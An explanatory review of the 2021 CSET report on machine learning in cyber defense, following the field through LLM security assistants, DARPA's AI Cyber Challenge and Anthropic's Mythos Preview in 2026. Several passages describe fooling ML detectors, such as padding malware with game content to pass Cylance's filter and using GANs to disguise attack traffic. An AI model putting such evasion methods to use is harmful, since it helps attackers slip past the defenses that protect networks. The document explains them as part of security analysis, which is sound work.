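# "Machine Learning and Cybersecurity: Hype and Reality": the 2021 CSET report and its claim of incremental gains

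## What the report claimed in 2021, and what it meant by "transformative"

"Machine Learning and Cybersecurity: Hype and Reality" is a June 2021 policy report on how much machine learning could help the people who defend computer networks. Machine learning (ML) is software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by hand. Micah Musser, a research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wrote the report with Ashton Garriott, a former semester research analyst there. They expected ML to bring defenders real but incremental gains, and not to transform the industry unless ML research itself made a further leap. They also did not expect ML to favor attackers or defenders overall.

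CSET opened in 2019 and writes mainly for US policymakers. Jessica Ji, an analyst on the same cybersecurity team, recalled in a 2026 Claroty podcast episode, *Jessica Ji on Frontier AI Models and Cybersecurity*, that the team began its work before companies were selling large language models (LLMs). LLMs are trained on vast amounts of text and can write and analyze text and code. OpenAI's GPT-3, a well-known LLM, existed by June 2021, and Musser and Garriott discussed it, but chiefly as a source of convincing prose.

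The claims made for AI in cybersecurity were much bolder. Darktrace (2017), a security company, launched a product that responded to attacks automatically and called it "a fundamental step change in the evolution of cyber defense." Other advertisements compared AI products to immune systems and swarms of organisms, while people in defense talked about software that would hunt down intruders on its own. Some independent experts were also hopeful. In his 2018 essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance*, Schneier argued that AI could shift the advantage toward defense.

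Musser and Garriott worried about two opposite mistakes. A policymaker who believed the advertisements might think a total transformation was a few years away. The same policymaker might then dismiss the technology after learning that ML had been used for important security work for nearly 20 years with no meaningful fall in the rate of attacks.

CSET had already studied attackers' use of ML in *Automating Cyber Attacks* (Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues, November 2020). Its five authors, including Musser, followed an intrusion from the choice of a target to the final damage. They judged ML "overhyped and yet still important," largely because ordinary automation already gave most attackers what they needed. The 2021 report has the same subtitle but covers defense. It reviews the academic literature and compares each proposed use of ML with the way defenders already did the job, without any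 original experiments.

### The four stages of defense

To organize that literature, Musser and Garriott divided a defender's work into four stages: prevention, detection, response and recovery, and active defense. They adapted these from the five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond, recover) in a widely used framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. ML was already common only in detection, so they combined the other four functions into two stages, and they added active defense themselves.

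Prevention means removing weaknesses before anyone uses them. For example, an office might install a software update the day it appears, because the update may close a vulnerability, a flaw in software or configuration that an attacker can exploit. The hardest vulnerabilities to guard against are zero-days, which the defender does not yet know about or has no patch for. Defenders also look for flaws themselves. In fuzzing, they feed a program many altered inputs to find the ones that make it fail, since a crash often points to a vulnerability. In a penetration test, they hire or assign skilled hackers to attack the defenders' network and report how they got in.

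Some attacks get through anyway, and detection means noticing them. A common example is an email service that scans attachments for malware (malicious software) before anyone opens them, or flags phishing messages, which are fraudulent emails meant to trick readers into giving up a password or running a harmful file. Spearphishing is phishing tailored to a particular person. Detection systems raise alerts about suspicious activity, but many are false, so someone has to decide which deserve a person's attention. Security staff call this alert triage.

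Response and recovery begin once the defender knows about an intrusion. A technician takes an infected laptop off the network, makes sure the intruder has no other way back in, and restores the files from a backup. This is simple enough with a single laptop, but during an attack on a whole company, staff may have to choose between shutting down machines the business needs and leaving the intruder inside.

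Musser and Garriott count any deliberate attempt to engage or study attackers, instead of waiting for them, as active defense. They considered three kinds: deception, threat intelligence, and attribution. One form of deception is a honeypot. For example, a firm might set up a fake server with a folder marked "payroll" that no employee has any reason to open, so anyone who opens it is probably an intruder. Threat intelligence means studying likely adversaries to anticipate them, and attribution means tying separate incidents to a single culprit. Striking back at the attacker would also count as active defense, but Musser and Garriott set it aside because its legal status is often unclear.

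### Two standards, and a definition with an "or" in it

Whether ML has changed cybersecurity depends on the comparison, and the report is more careful about this than most writing on the subject. CSET advertised it by asking whether ML would give defenders a decisive advantage or just help them keep pace. Musser and Garriott turned that question into two standards.

The counterfactual standard compares defenders' present position with where they would be today without ML, all else being equal. By this measure, the report gave ML a great deal of credit. It noted that in some industries the number of events that might signal an attack had grown from several hundred a day to several million, too many for any staff to review by hand. This is the standard that matters to practitioners, who have to deal with however many events arrive.

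The historical standard compares the present with the past, and with the most likely future. Under this standard, a policymaker would ask whether networks are getting safer and whether the shortage of trained staff is becoming less of a worry. A technology can do very well by the counterfactual standard without bringing about either improvement.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's security team used to receive 1,000 alerts a day and reviewed them all. Attacks multiply, and the number rises to 10,000. The company then buys an ML system that correctly screens out 90 percent, leaving 1,000 for people to review. Saving the team 9,000 alerts a day is an enormous gain by the counterfactual standard, but there is no gain by the historical standard, because the team still has 1,000 alerts a day to review, as it did before attacks increased.

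A better filter would reduce the number of alerts people see, but perhaps not for long. If the system screened out 95 percent of 10,000 daily alerts, people would see 500, half the old load. If the total then doubled to 20,000, the same filter would leave 1,000, as many as before. To keep the load at 1,000, the filter has to improve as the volume grows, from screening out 90 percent of 10,000 alerts to 99 percent of 100,000.

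Musser and Garriott tied "transformative" to the historical standard. They called a technology transformative if it lowers the total number of threats that need a human response and keeps that number down, or if it meaningfully alters the practice of cybersecurity. A technology that only helps defenders keep up with growing threats does not qualify. The 90 percent filter therefore fails the first part of the definition, and the 95 percent filter passes only while the volume of threats stays constant.

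This test is hard to pass. It is also odd in one respect, because the result depends on how active attackers are as well as on how good the technology is. A filter could improve every year and still fail the test if attacks increased enough. But the remaining workload is what matters to someone deciding whether a country can safely train fewer security specialists.

The "or" in the definition means that a technology can also qualify by changing what defenders do, even if they face just as many threats. If honeypots became so cheap that every small business ran one, the number of incidents needing a person might stay the same, or even rise as the decoys caught more intruders. Honeypots would still meet the definition if practice had changed enough, but the report does not specify how much change is enough. The first part of the definition can be counted, at least in principle, whereas two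 informed people could look at the same security team and disagree about whether its work had changed "meaningfully".

"Machine Learning and Cybersecurity: Hype and Reality" concluded in 2021 that ML-based detection had mostly let defenders keep pace with the threat, but had not transformed the core of their work or made the skills shortage much less worrying. The report's introduction reserves "transformative" for the historical kind of change, but one passage near the end calls ML "transformative" by counterfactual standards. The conclusion that ML "is not presently a transformational technology" rests on the historical standard.

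### Four conclusions and their conditions

Musser and Garriott expected steady improvement in spotting and sorting possible attacks, especially at companies with a lot of data. They saw most of the new tools as elaborations of old methods. ML also adds weaknesses, since an attacker can tamper with a model's training data or craft an input that fools it.

The report found that ML was less common in the other three stages but was advancing. It might fully or partly automate some of the work of finding vulnerabilities, deceiving intruders and disrupting attacks. Many of the most ambitious applications still needed major breakthroughs in ML.

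The report is known for its third conclusion, that overall gains would "continue to be incremental rather than transformative for the cybersecurity industry." The fourth is that ML was unlikely to fundamentally change the offense-defense balance, the relative advantage of attacking over defending, in either direction, though a particular application might well favor one side.

The report claimed that ML would not transform the industry "barring additional breakthroughs," so a large enough breakthrough would not, strictly speaking, prove the forecast wrong. Musser and Garriott gave the example of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to pick the actions that earn a reward. Such programs had mastered complicated games, but simulating realistic computer networks took too much computation. If researchers found a way to simulate large networks with less computation,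 the programs might take on much harder security tasks. A big enough advance might even let software make many of the high-level decisions in responding to an attack, which Musser and Garriott did not otherwise foresee.

The report described the possibility that ML tools would take over whole stretches of the four-stage model at once as remote in the "near- to medium-term future," but didn't say how many years that meant. It called its conclusions "preliminary, not predictive," because much would depend on how attackers and defenders invested in the technology and used it. This is slightly at odds with the summary, which says what the authors "anticipate." They were probably judging what the techniques of 2021 could do, and were less sure what people would do with them.

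### The exception, and the advice to policymakers

Musser and Garriott thought ML could have a large effect even without a breakthrough, by putting neglected defenses within reach of many more organizations. They cited survey results in which upwards of 90 percent of organizations used antivirus products, while the share using honeypots or related technologies might be as low as 25 percent. A honeypot that sets itself up and blends into an existing network could therefore give most organizations a new defense, whereas a better malware detector would improve one that nearly all of them already have. Intruders who know that decoys are common would also have to second-guess every inviting file. This change in practice, brought about by wider use, would satisfy one of the alternatives in the report's definition of "transformative."

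The report recommended that defenders keep investing in promising ML tools and that the federal government promote that work where it could. It warned policymakers not to treat better tools as a replacement for training more security workers or enforcing secure practices across federal agencies. It also urged them to ask what ML could do for a specific task, instead of what it would do to cybersecurity as a whole.

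Musser and Garriott considered only what ML could do technically. They set aside privacy, the law on collecting security data, and the economics of deploying newer methods, all of which affect the outcome. Omitting the economics leaves a real gap, because their hopes for wider access to neglected defenses depend heavily on what those defenses cost to run. They also left out organizations with unusual needs, such as companies that rely on industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment like power plants. CSET covered attacks on those systems in a separate study.

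The press took the report as a caution. According to CSET's summary of its story, the news site Axios said that AI was "far from a panacea." Schneier (2021) reposted the report's four conclusions on his blog in *The Future of Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, and one regular commenter complained that people had been saying almost the same about computers since the 1960s. That August, on the Bank Automation News episode *Separating AI cybersecurity hype from reality* (2021), Musser said, by CSET's account, that some of the techniques vendors were marketing as AI had been around for 20 years.

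## The evidence in 2021, task by task

Musser's remark about 20-year-old techniques was also the report's first argument. Before turning to new research, Musser and Garriott reviewed three tasks in which ML had a long history: spam filtering, intrusion detection and malware detection. In all three, they found steady refinement of old methods and no sharp change when deep learning took off in the 2010s. Deep learning, which was behind most of that decade's advances in AI, uses neural networks made of many layers of simple calculating units that adjust themselves to examples.

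### Spam, intrusions and malware

Early spam blockers used lists of known bad addresses and of words such as "free". They rejected any message that matched, and so lost some legitimate mail. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) instead described a program that counted how often each word appeared in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, then used the counts to calculate the probability that a message containing that word was spam. Graham counted each appearance in legitimate mail twice, because losing a legitimate message is much worse than having to delete spam.

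When a new message arrived, the program picked out the fifteen words whose probabilities lay furthest from 50 percent and combined them. For two words with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the risk score is

p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)).

In Graham's mail, "sex" had a spam probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99. Multiplying them gives 0.9603, and multiplying the chances that each word is innocent (0.03 and 0.01) gives 0.0003. The score is therefore 0.9603 / 0.9606, or 99.97 percent, above the 90 percent at which the program treated a message as spam. Innocent words lower the score. "Describe" and "continuation" each had a probability of 0.01, and a message with all four words would score about 25 percent and reach the inbox.

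Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 without losing any real mail, though he tested it only on mail like his own. By 2021 the big email services had far more elaborate filters. Some used technical details in the message header, recognized phrases, or tracked whom a user normally wrote to. But Graham's 2002 work already included at least two of these ideas. His program read the headers, and he had suggested scoring pairs of words.

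Intrusion detection has an even longer history and comes in two kinds. Misuse-based detection looks for activity that resembles past attacks. If certain malware always contacts a particular website, a defender can write a rule that raises an alert whenever a machine on the network contacts that site. ML can learn such signs from labeled examples of past attacks, so people don't have to write the rules. These systems are fast and raise few false alarms, but they offer little protection against new kinds of attacks.

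Anomaly-based detection models normal activity and flags departures from it, so in theory it can catch a completely new attack. But normal activity varies a lot. An accountant who works through the night before a tax deadline looks unusual but is harmless. If the definition of "normal" is too strict, the system flags her, but loosening it too much can let an intruder go undetected. When millions of office workers began working from home in 2020 because of COVID-19, many businesses found that their baselines no longer matched normal activity. For this reason, many organizations use anomaly detection only as a supplement.

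Even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when real intrusions are rare. David Brumley, who led the winning team in a 2016 contest for autonomous security software, gives an example in ForAllSecure's *Why I'm Not Sold On Machine Learning In Autonomous Security*, first published in 2019. If one event in a million is a real intrusion and the detector is 99 percent accurate, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms for every true one. An analyst can handle about ten events an hour, according to a rule of thumb that Brumley credits to Michael Collins of the University of Southern California, so checking those alarms would take roughly 1,000 hours.

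Malware detection began with signatures, short sequences of bytes taken from known malicious files. Attackers got around them by writing malware that changes each time it spreads. A polymorphic virus might encrypt itself with a new key for every copy, while a metamorphic one rewrites its own code without changing what it does. By some estimates, up to 94 percent of malicious programs had polymorphic traits in 2018. ML is good at finding what such variants have in common, and IBM researchers were already trying neural networks on one class of viruses in 1996. Defenders can also look for such malware by running a suspicious file in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine, and watching what it tries to do.

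For misuse-based intrusion detection, Musser and Garriott relied on a 2018 review by Yang Xin and colleagues. Across the several dozen experimental results it covered, deep learning was not reliably more accurate than methods decades older. Researchers often got the best results by letting several different models vote, which suggests that no single design was clearly ahead. Google said in 2018 that its system for catching malicious Android apps also combined deep learning with simpler methods, including logistic regression, a statistical tool from the 19th century.

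For malware, the evidence was a direct comparison of deep learning with an older method, the random forest, in which many decision trees vote. Rathore, Agarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Malware Detection using Machine Learning and Deep Learning*, counted how often each basic processor instruction appeared in 11,308 malicious and 2,819 harmless Windows programs, then trained a random forest and several neural networks on the counts. The forest was 99.78 percent accurate. The best neural networks reached 98.99 percent, which means they made more than four times as many errors. Rathore and colleagues wrote that deep learning "may be overkill" for this dataset. However, the malware dated from 2012 and 2013, and the harmless files came with Windows, so the dataset lacked the ordinary variety of software on an office computer.

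### Ratings for the newer methods

Musser and Garriott then looked at what newer kinds of ML might add at each of their four stages. They gave every task two rough ratings, one for how much the task matters and one for how far new AI could transform it. These are the ratings for prevention and detection:

| Stage | Task | Significance of task | Transformative potential of new AI |
|---|---|---|---|
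| Prevention | Fuzzing | High | Medium-high |
| Prevention | Penetration testing | High | Medium-high |
| Prevention | Sorting bug reports | Medium | Medium |
| Prevention | Judging how severe a vulnerability is | Medium | Medium-low |
| Detection | Accurate detection | High | Low |
| Detection | Alert triage | Medium-high | Medium |
| Detection | Hardening detectors against deception | Medium-high | Medium-low |

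Accurate detection, the use of ML that vendors promoted most, has the lowest score for potential. The highest scores go to prevention, where ML was still rare. These scores apply only to the task itself, however, so a tool that transformed fuzzing might not transform cybersecurity as a whole.

### Prevention

Brumley's team won the Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 contest sponsored by the US defense research agency DARPA. Teams entered programs that had to find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. Several teams tried using ML to find flaws, but the winning program, Mayhem, found them without it. Mayhem combined a fuzzer with symbolic execution, a technique that works through a program's logic to determine which inputs could make it crash. Hand-written rules controlled both. Full autonomy did not require ML, although by 2021 experts disagreed about whether a new contest would have the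 same result.

Fuzzing was one reason to think it might not. An ordinary fuzzer spreads its effort fairly evenly over a program, but about 80 percent of the bugs tend to be in 20 percent of the code. In *NeuFuzz*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) tried to direct the effort better by training a neural network on the paths that inputs take through programs with known vulnerabilities and through patched programs of the same kind. Their fuzzer favored inputs whose paths resembled the vulnerable ones and generated more variations of them. It kept the other inputs in its queue in case the network was wrong.

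Musser and Garriott reported that NeuFuzz found three times as many inputs that crashed programs as an adapted version of a popular open-source fuzzer. Many inputs can trigger the same flaw, so this does not mean it found three times as many vulnerabilities. A more solid result is that Wang and colleagues found 28 new security bugs in real software, 21 of which received entries in the public catalog of vulnerabilities.

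Researchers hoped that reinforcement learning could improve automated penetration testing. A large organization could pay tens of thousands of dollars for a test by human experts. Automated tools such as Metasploit were cheaper, but they just ran through a list of known exploits without any strategy. In simulations, reinforcement learning programs could produce plausible strategies, and they learned faster when given a few human examples.

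The simulated networks typically had around ten machines. Size matters because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of machines. Even if a program tracks only whether it has broken into each machine, ten machines can be in 1,024 different combinations of states, 20 in more than a million, and 100 in about 10³⁰. A real network also has many kinds of software and many possible moves at every step. For the limit on network size, Musser and Garriott cited Schwartz (2019), *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning*. The field was so young that this standard reference had begun as an undergraduate honors thesis at the University of Queensland.

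Two smaller applications were closer to everyday use. Microsoft trained a model on more than a million of its own bug reports and showed that it could identify security bugs from the titles alone. Other researchers predicted which vulnerabilities attackers would exploit, and there was some evidence that organizations using such predictions could patch much less and still reduce their risk by about the same amount.

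### Detection

New methods helped at the detection stage mostly after simpler systems had raised an alert. Some organizations used deep learning to rank these alerts so that analysts could start with the most serious. Musser and Garriott thought this would be an "enormous benefit" because many detection systems raised more false alerts than anyone could investigate. Ranking worked best for large organizations, which have plenty of data about normal traffic and different attacks.

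ML detectors had a weakness that older ones lacked. A small change to a file, too slight for a person to care about, can completely alter how an ML model classifies it. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. Another risk came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train two neural networks against each other, one to produce fakes and the other to detect them. Researchers had used GANs to disguise attack traffic well enough to get past intrusion detectors, including detectors that did not use ML. Defenders could greatly improve a system's accuracy against such fakes by training it on them, but some researchers doubted that the field was making real progress on the underlying problem.

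A well-known failure involved Cylance, a security company with an ML-based malware detector. In Musser and Garriott's reconstruction, the detector worked fairly well but also blocked some legitimate video games. The company apparently fixed this with a second model, which compared each file with a list of approved games and let through anything similar enough. In 2019 outside security researchers found that they could exploit this fix by adding material from one popular game to malicious files, nearly 90 percent of which then passed as harmless.

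Musser and Garriott take this case to show how hard it is to put ML into a real product, since the core model seems not to have had the flaw. Six months later, in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (2021), their CSET colleague Wyatt Hoffman described what appears to be the same case. He attributed the problem to the learning itself, saying the model had come to associate certain sequences of characters with harmless files. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because better engineering would fix a careless add-on but might not fix a model's tendency to rely on convenient patterns.

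### Response, recovery and active defense

The evidence was weakest for using ML to respond after an alarm. Musser and Garriott knew of no significant research showing that an ML system could automate a wide range of responses to many types of attack. They did find narrower experiments in moving target defense, in which a defender rearranges parts of a network during an attack. In one, a reinforcement learning program had to decide when to reset a machine to its original state, with incomplete information about whether an attacker had compromised it. Each reset carried a penalty, and the program learned a sensible balance between that penalty and the risk of leaving an attacker in place. Programs in similar studies learned when to isolate suspect machines from the rest of the network.

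All of this happened in extremely simplified simulations. An intrusion lacks the clear rules and clear winner of a game like Go, which ML had mastered, and a defending program would also have to choose its moves in real time. DARPA had been funding software to respond to botnets, networks of hijacked machines, since 2017, but the project was still under way.

Active defense looked more promising, partly because a deception can work without being perfect. During the 2017 French presidential election, Emmanuel Macron's campaign knew that Russian hackers were after its email, and it planted forged messages among the real ones. The hackers couldn't easily tell the forgeries from the real messages and eventually leaked both, which limited the damage. Musser and Garriott expected language models like GPT-3 to make such decoy documents easy to produce. In 2016, the Mayhem team had used ML to generate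 traffic that looked like an attack, and rival teams wasted time trying to stop it.

Honeypots were a more practical case. Staff often have to set up and maintain a convincing one by hand, which is expensive for a small organization. Researchers had built honeypots that used reinforcement learning to keep an intruder busy for as long as possible and, ideally, to trick the intruder into downloading software the defender chose. Musser and Garriott thought this might automate much of the upkeep, though they did not call it a game-changer.

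ML could help with parts of attribution. It could group similar attacks, or compare programmers' habits, which give their code something like a personal style. But attackers borrow code from one another, and a well-resourced group employs many programmers. Tying an attack to a government also takes political judgment, which ML could not supply. Most companies had little use for attribution, since they cannot legally strike back.

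### Why detection gains would stay incremental

Musser and Garriott gave three reasons for expecting only modest gains from better detection. The simplest is that threats also grow, so a steadily improving detector may only keep the workload from growing.

Musser and Garriott also pointed out that a defense has to work every time, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If a detector stops 99 percent of attempts, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. This is a good argument against expecting a perfect filter, but it is less decisive for a whole network, where an intruder who gets past one detector still has to move around without setting off others. Musser and Garriott acknowledged that defenders also have an advantage, since they can collect far more data about their networks than an outsider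 can.

The remaining reason is that ML adds weaknesses of its own, including awkward fixes like the one at Cylance. CSET developed this point in two later reports. Hoffman argued that accuracy and robustness may fundamentally conflict. He gave the example of an image classifier that separates wolves from huskies by checking for snow. The shortcut improves accuracy when most wolf photographs contain snow, but anyone can fool the system by adding snow to a picture of a husky. Training the classifier to ignore snow prevents this but makes it worse at recognizing wolves.

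For a malware detector, the same choice is between catching more ordinary malware and resisting disguised malware. Hoffman thought ML might be easiest to use widely in vulnerability testing, where the security of the ML system itself is less of a concern. That fits the high ratings for fuzzing and penetration testing.

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) explained why such flaws tend to last. A programmer can usually patch an ordinary vulnerability by changing the code. But a flaw in an ML model comes from how the training data and training method interact, so removing it may require expensive retraining, make the model worse at its normal work, or be impossible. Owners may therefore keep running a system they know is vulnerable.

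It is less clear how often attackers took advantage of this. Musser and colleagues wrote in 2023 that attacks on AI systems had mostly occurred in research settings, with some evidence of real cases. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of ML practitioners, also found real cases of evasion and data tampering, but they were less common than ordinary security incidents. Neither source was specifically about security products, which attackers are sure to try to evade, as spammers have done with email filters for decades.

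### How far the evidence could be trusted

Much of the research behind these judgments used old or artificial data. In an endnote, Musser and Garriott reported that roughly 75 percent of the previous decade's top-cited papers on ML for intrusion detection relied on datasets from 1998 to 2000, or on later variants of them. They cited *A Taxonomy of Network Threats and the Effect of Current Datasets*, a 2018 review by Hindy, Brosset and colleagues. The review's table of prominent studies repeatedly lists KDD-99, a dataset from 1999, and the same four kinds of attack: probing a network, overwhelming it with traffic, breaking in from outside, and turning an ordinary account into one with full control. Hindy and colleagues warned that the available datasets lacked the properties of real traffic and contained many obsolete threats.

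This is a bigger problem for the report than its place in an endnote suggests. A detector that does well on traffic from 1999 may fail on a modern network, which supports the doubts about vendors' claims. But the finding that deep learning was no better than older methods rests on the same kind of data. Deep learning tends to do better than older methods when data is plentiful, as Musser and Garriott noted, and a small benchmark that a random forest already gets 99.78 percent right leaves hardly any room to show an advantage. The academic results were therefore a poor guide to what a company with billions of recent events could achieve. Better support for the claim of incremental gains came from industry, where many security companies still made significant use of simpler models, and from the job market. CSET had found that demand for people with skills in both ML and cybersecurity grew only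 slowly during the 2010s, which would be strange if ML were transforming defenders' work.

Other academics worried about the gap between research and practice. *Mind the Gap* (2020) recounts the problems that Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson had identified in intrusion detection a decade earlier. For example, ML is better at finding similarities than outliers, and in security each mistake has serious consequences. The paper also cites work in which malware detectors missed far more malware outside the laboratory, partly because the proportion of malicious files was different. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) identified ten common pitfalls that can make a security system look better than it is, and found them throughout the field, including in research on discovering vulnerabilities.

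The warning about vulnerability research turned out to be justified for some fuzzers. Dongdong She and colleagues (2018) reported in *NEUZZ* that their neural fuzzer reached three times as much new program behavior in 24 hours as its conventional rivals. In *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing*, Nicolae and Eisele (2023) used more than 11 years of processor time to retest fuzzers of that type. They found that the original performance claims did not hold and that standard fuzzers almost always outperformed them. NeuFuzz is a different type of fuzzer, so its results may well stand. Still, the medium-high rating for fuzzing drew on a literature in which a reported threefold improvement could fail to replicate.

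Brumley was more skeptical than Musser and Garriott, who cited him as a dissenter from the broad agreement that ML offers defenders significant benefits. He thought ML might add a little accuracy and keep out unsophisticated attackers, but that determined ones would soon learn to evade it. He trusted fuzzing more, with or without ML, because anyone can reproduce a crash and attackers do not choose which programs a defender tests. His company, ForAllSecure, sells a testing product named Mayhem, so he had a commercial interest in that conclusion. His arithmetic about false alarms is still correct, but it is an argument against letting a detector act alone. It is also the best argument for alert triage, because a second system that correctly dismissed most of those 9,999 false alarms would save an analyst hundreds of hours.

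## Language models in defenders' work, 2023 to 2026

Companies soon tried LLMs for sorting and explaining alerts, although Musser and Garriott had expected such models to help mainly with writing. In their 2021 report, the two described programs that might answer a phishing email, pretend to fall for it, and ask for the scammer's bank routing number, which investigators could then trace. DARPA was already funding research on such replies. Musser and Garriott also thought language models could write bug reports and decoy documents like the emails the Macron campaign forged.

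The 2021 CSET report *Machine Learning and Cybersecurity: Hype and Reality* named a possible game changer, a cheaper way to simulate large networks so that reinforcement learning programs could practice on them. The biggest change came instead from general-purpose models trained on trillions of words. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), noted that these models were increasingly beating specialized ones. The best coding models were either general-purpose language models or derived from them. From late 2024 the leading models were "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

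Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, and security suits this training because a computer can check many of the answers, such as whether an attempt to crash a program worked. So reinforcement learning did turn out to matter, but developers applied it to models that could already read code. To learn to find flaws in a program, such a model needs a copy to practice on, which is much easier to supply than a realistic simulation of a company's network.

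### Assistants for security analysts

The first products were more modest. Microsoft tested its own, an LLM assistant called Copilot for Security, on 147 security professionals and 149 novices. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) gave a randomly chosen half of each group the assistant inside Microsoft's Defender security software. The other half used Defender alone. The tasks drew on two staged attacks, one involving ransomware (malware that locks files until the victim pays) and one involving a fraudster who took over an employee's email account. Participants analyzed the attackers' scripts, answered questions about an incident report, wrote a summary and chose a response.

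| Effect of having Copilot | Professionals | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions | 7% higher | 35% higher |
| Time for all tasks, at equal accuracy | 23% less | 26% less |
| Time for the response task, at equal accuracy | 26% more | 19% less (not statistically significant) |
| Key facts in the written summary, out of 15 | 6.95, against 4.67 without Copilot | 10.6, against 5.9 without Copilot |

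Novices with Copilot averaged 9.67 points out of 15 on the multiple-choice questions, slightly more than the 9.07 that professionals scored without it. If this result held in real work, it would ease the skills shortage considerably. But Edelman and colleagues acknowledged that their tasks closely matched Copilot's features, and that a real analyst also has to work out which questions to ask. The professionals had none of their usual tools apart from Defender.

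Even without Copilot, novices included more of the key facts in their summaries than professionals did, which suggests that the summary score is a poor measure of expertise. An LLM graded the summaries without instructions to look for unsupported claims, and Copilot users could paste in the summary Copilot had written for them.

Professionals with Copilot lost time only on the response task. It was the shortest of the four, and Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open, so that delay may explain the result. Novices with Copilot thought it had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the control group finished only five minutes later, partly because many of its members gave up.

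From late 2023 to early 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tested AI products for detecting vulnerabilities, mainly new ones that used LLMs. Its staff used them in security assessments of other federal agencies' networks and in a controlled environment. The agency submitted its report in July 2024. According to its fact sheet, *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection*, the tools worked best as a supplement to existing ones. In some cases analysts needed substantial time to learn them, for an improvement that "may be negligible." Some tools also behaved unpredictably, in ways that were hard to troubleshoot.

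Withers cited both tests in September 2025 when he judged that the practical effects of the most advanced models on cybersecurity "remain largely incremental for now." He also quoted David McKeown, a senior information security officer at the US Defense Department, who had been looking for uses of AI in cybersecurity in March 2024 and was "not seeing too many." Withers's judgment is close to the 2021 forecast, but the evidence was already old. CISA had considered only products available by the end of 2023, before the first reasoning models. Withers described what overworked security teams had adopted, and he warned that the models were improving quickly.

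A month later Microsoft published a trial of alert triage, the detection task that Musser and Garriott had the most hope for. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested an AI agent, a program that uses an LLM to carry out a series of steps on its own. The agent sorted emails that employees had reported as possible phishing and explained its verdicts to the analysts. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many real attacks per minute as a control group, and their verdicts were 77 percent more accurate.

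Part of this gain came from putting the reports in a better order, which helps explain its size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 reported emails are real attacks and each email takes a minute to read. An analyst who reads them in random order finds about one attack every ten minutes. If the agent moves all ten to the front of the queue, the analyst finds one every minute, but 90 emails are still waiting. The workload falls only if the company trusts the agent enough to leave those 90 unread. This speed is valuable during an attack, but it does not show that fewer threats need a person. The figure also comes from a vendor's test of its own product, like the Copilot results.

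### The AI Cyber Challenge

Progress in finding vulnerabilities was easier to measure. In August 2025 DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a successor to the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, which Mayhem had won without using ML to find flaws. LLMs were central to the 2025 contest, in which seven teams entered autonomous systems that had to find and patch flaws the organizers had planted in real open-source software.

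According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems searched 54 million lines of code and together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent). They patched 43 (68 percent), taking an average of 45 minutes per patch. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37 percent and patched 25 percent.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. The results slides, Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, show that this is the cost of one success of any kind, such as proving that a flaw exists or submitting a working patch. Several teams could succeed on the same flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total, $82,000 of it on language models and the rest on other computing. That is about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws they found, planted and real. Seven teams were duplicating one another's work, so a single team would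 have spent less. Both $152 and $5,000 are low compared with the tens of thousands of dollars that one penetration test could cost in 2021.

The real flaws are more informative than the planted ones because nobody knew they were there. The teams found 18, with 12 in Java programs and six in programs written in C, an older language that much basic software still uses. They produced 11 patches for the Java flaws and none for those in C. The finalists then continued working on real software for prize money, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that they had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026. Musser and Garriott had picked the right area, giving fuzzing and penetration testing their highest scores for potential at the prevention stage. But they expected the improvement to come from neural networks that steered fuzzers and from reinforcement learning in small simulated networks.

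### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled humans. It kept the model from the public and, through a program called Project Glasswing, gave access to selected companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could secure their software first.

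Six weeks later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

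Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and estimated that 6,202 were high or critical. Human reviewers, most of them from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 were real, but agreed with the high or critical rating for only 1,094. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75.

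*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, separated two skills that the announcement had combined. One is finding a vulnerability in code, and the other is exploiting it by working out the exact input that makes an attack succeed. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured exploitation, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI had no doubt that the model was a big advance in exploitation.

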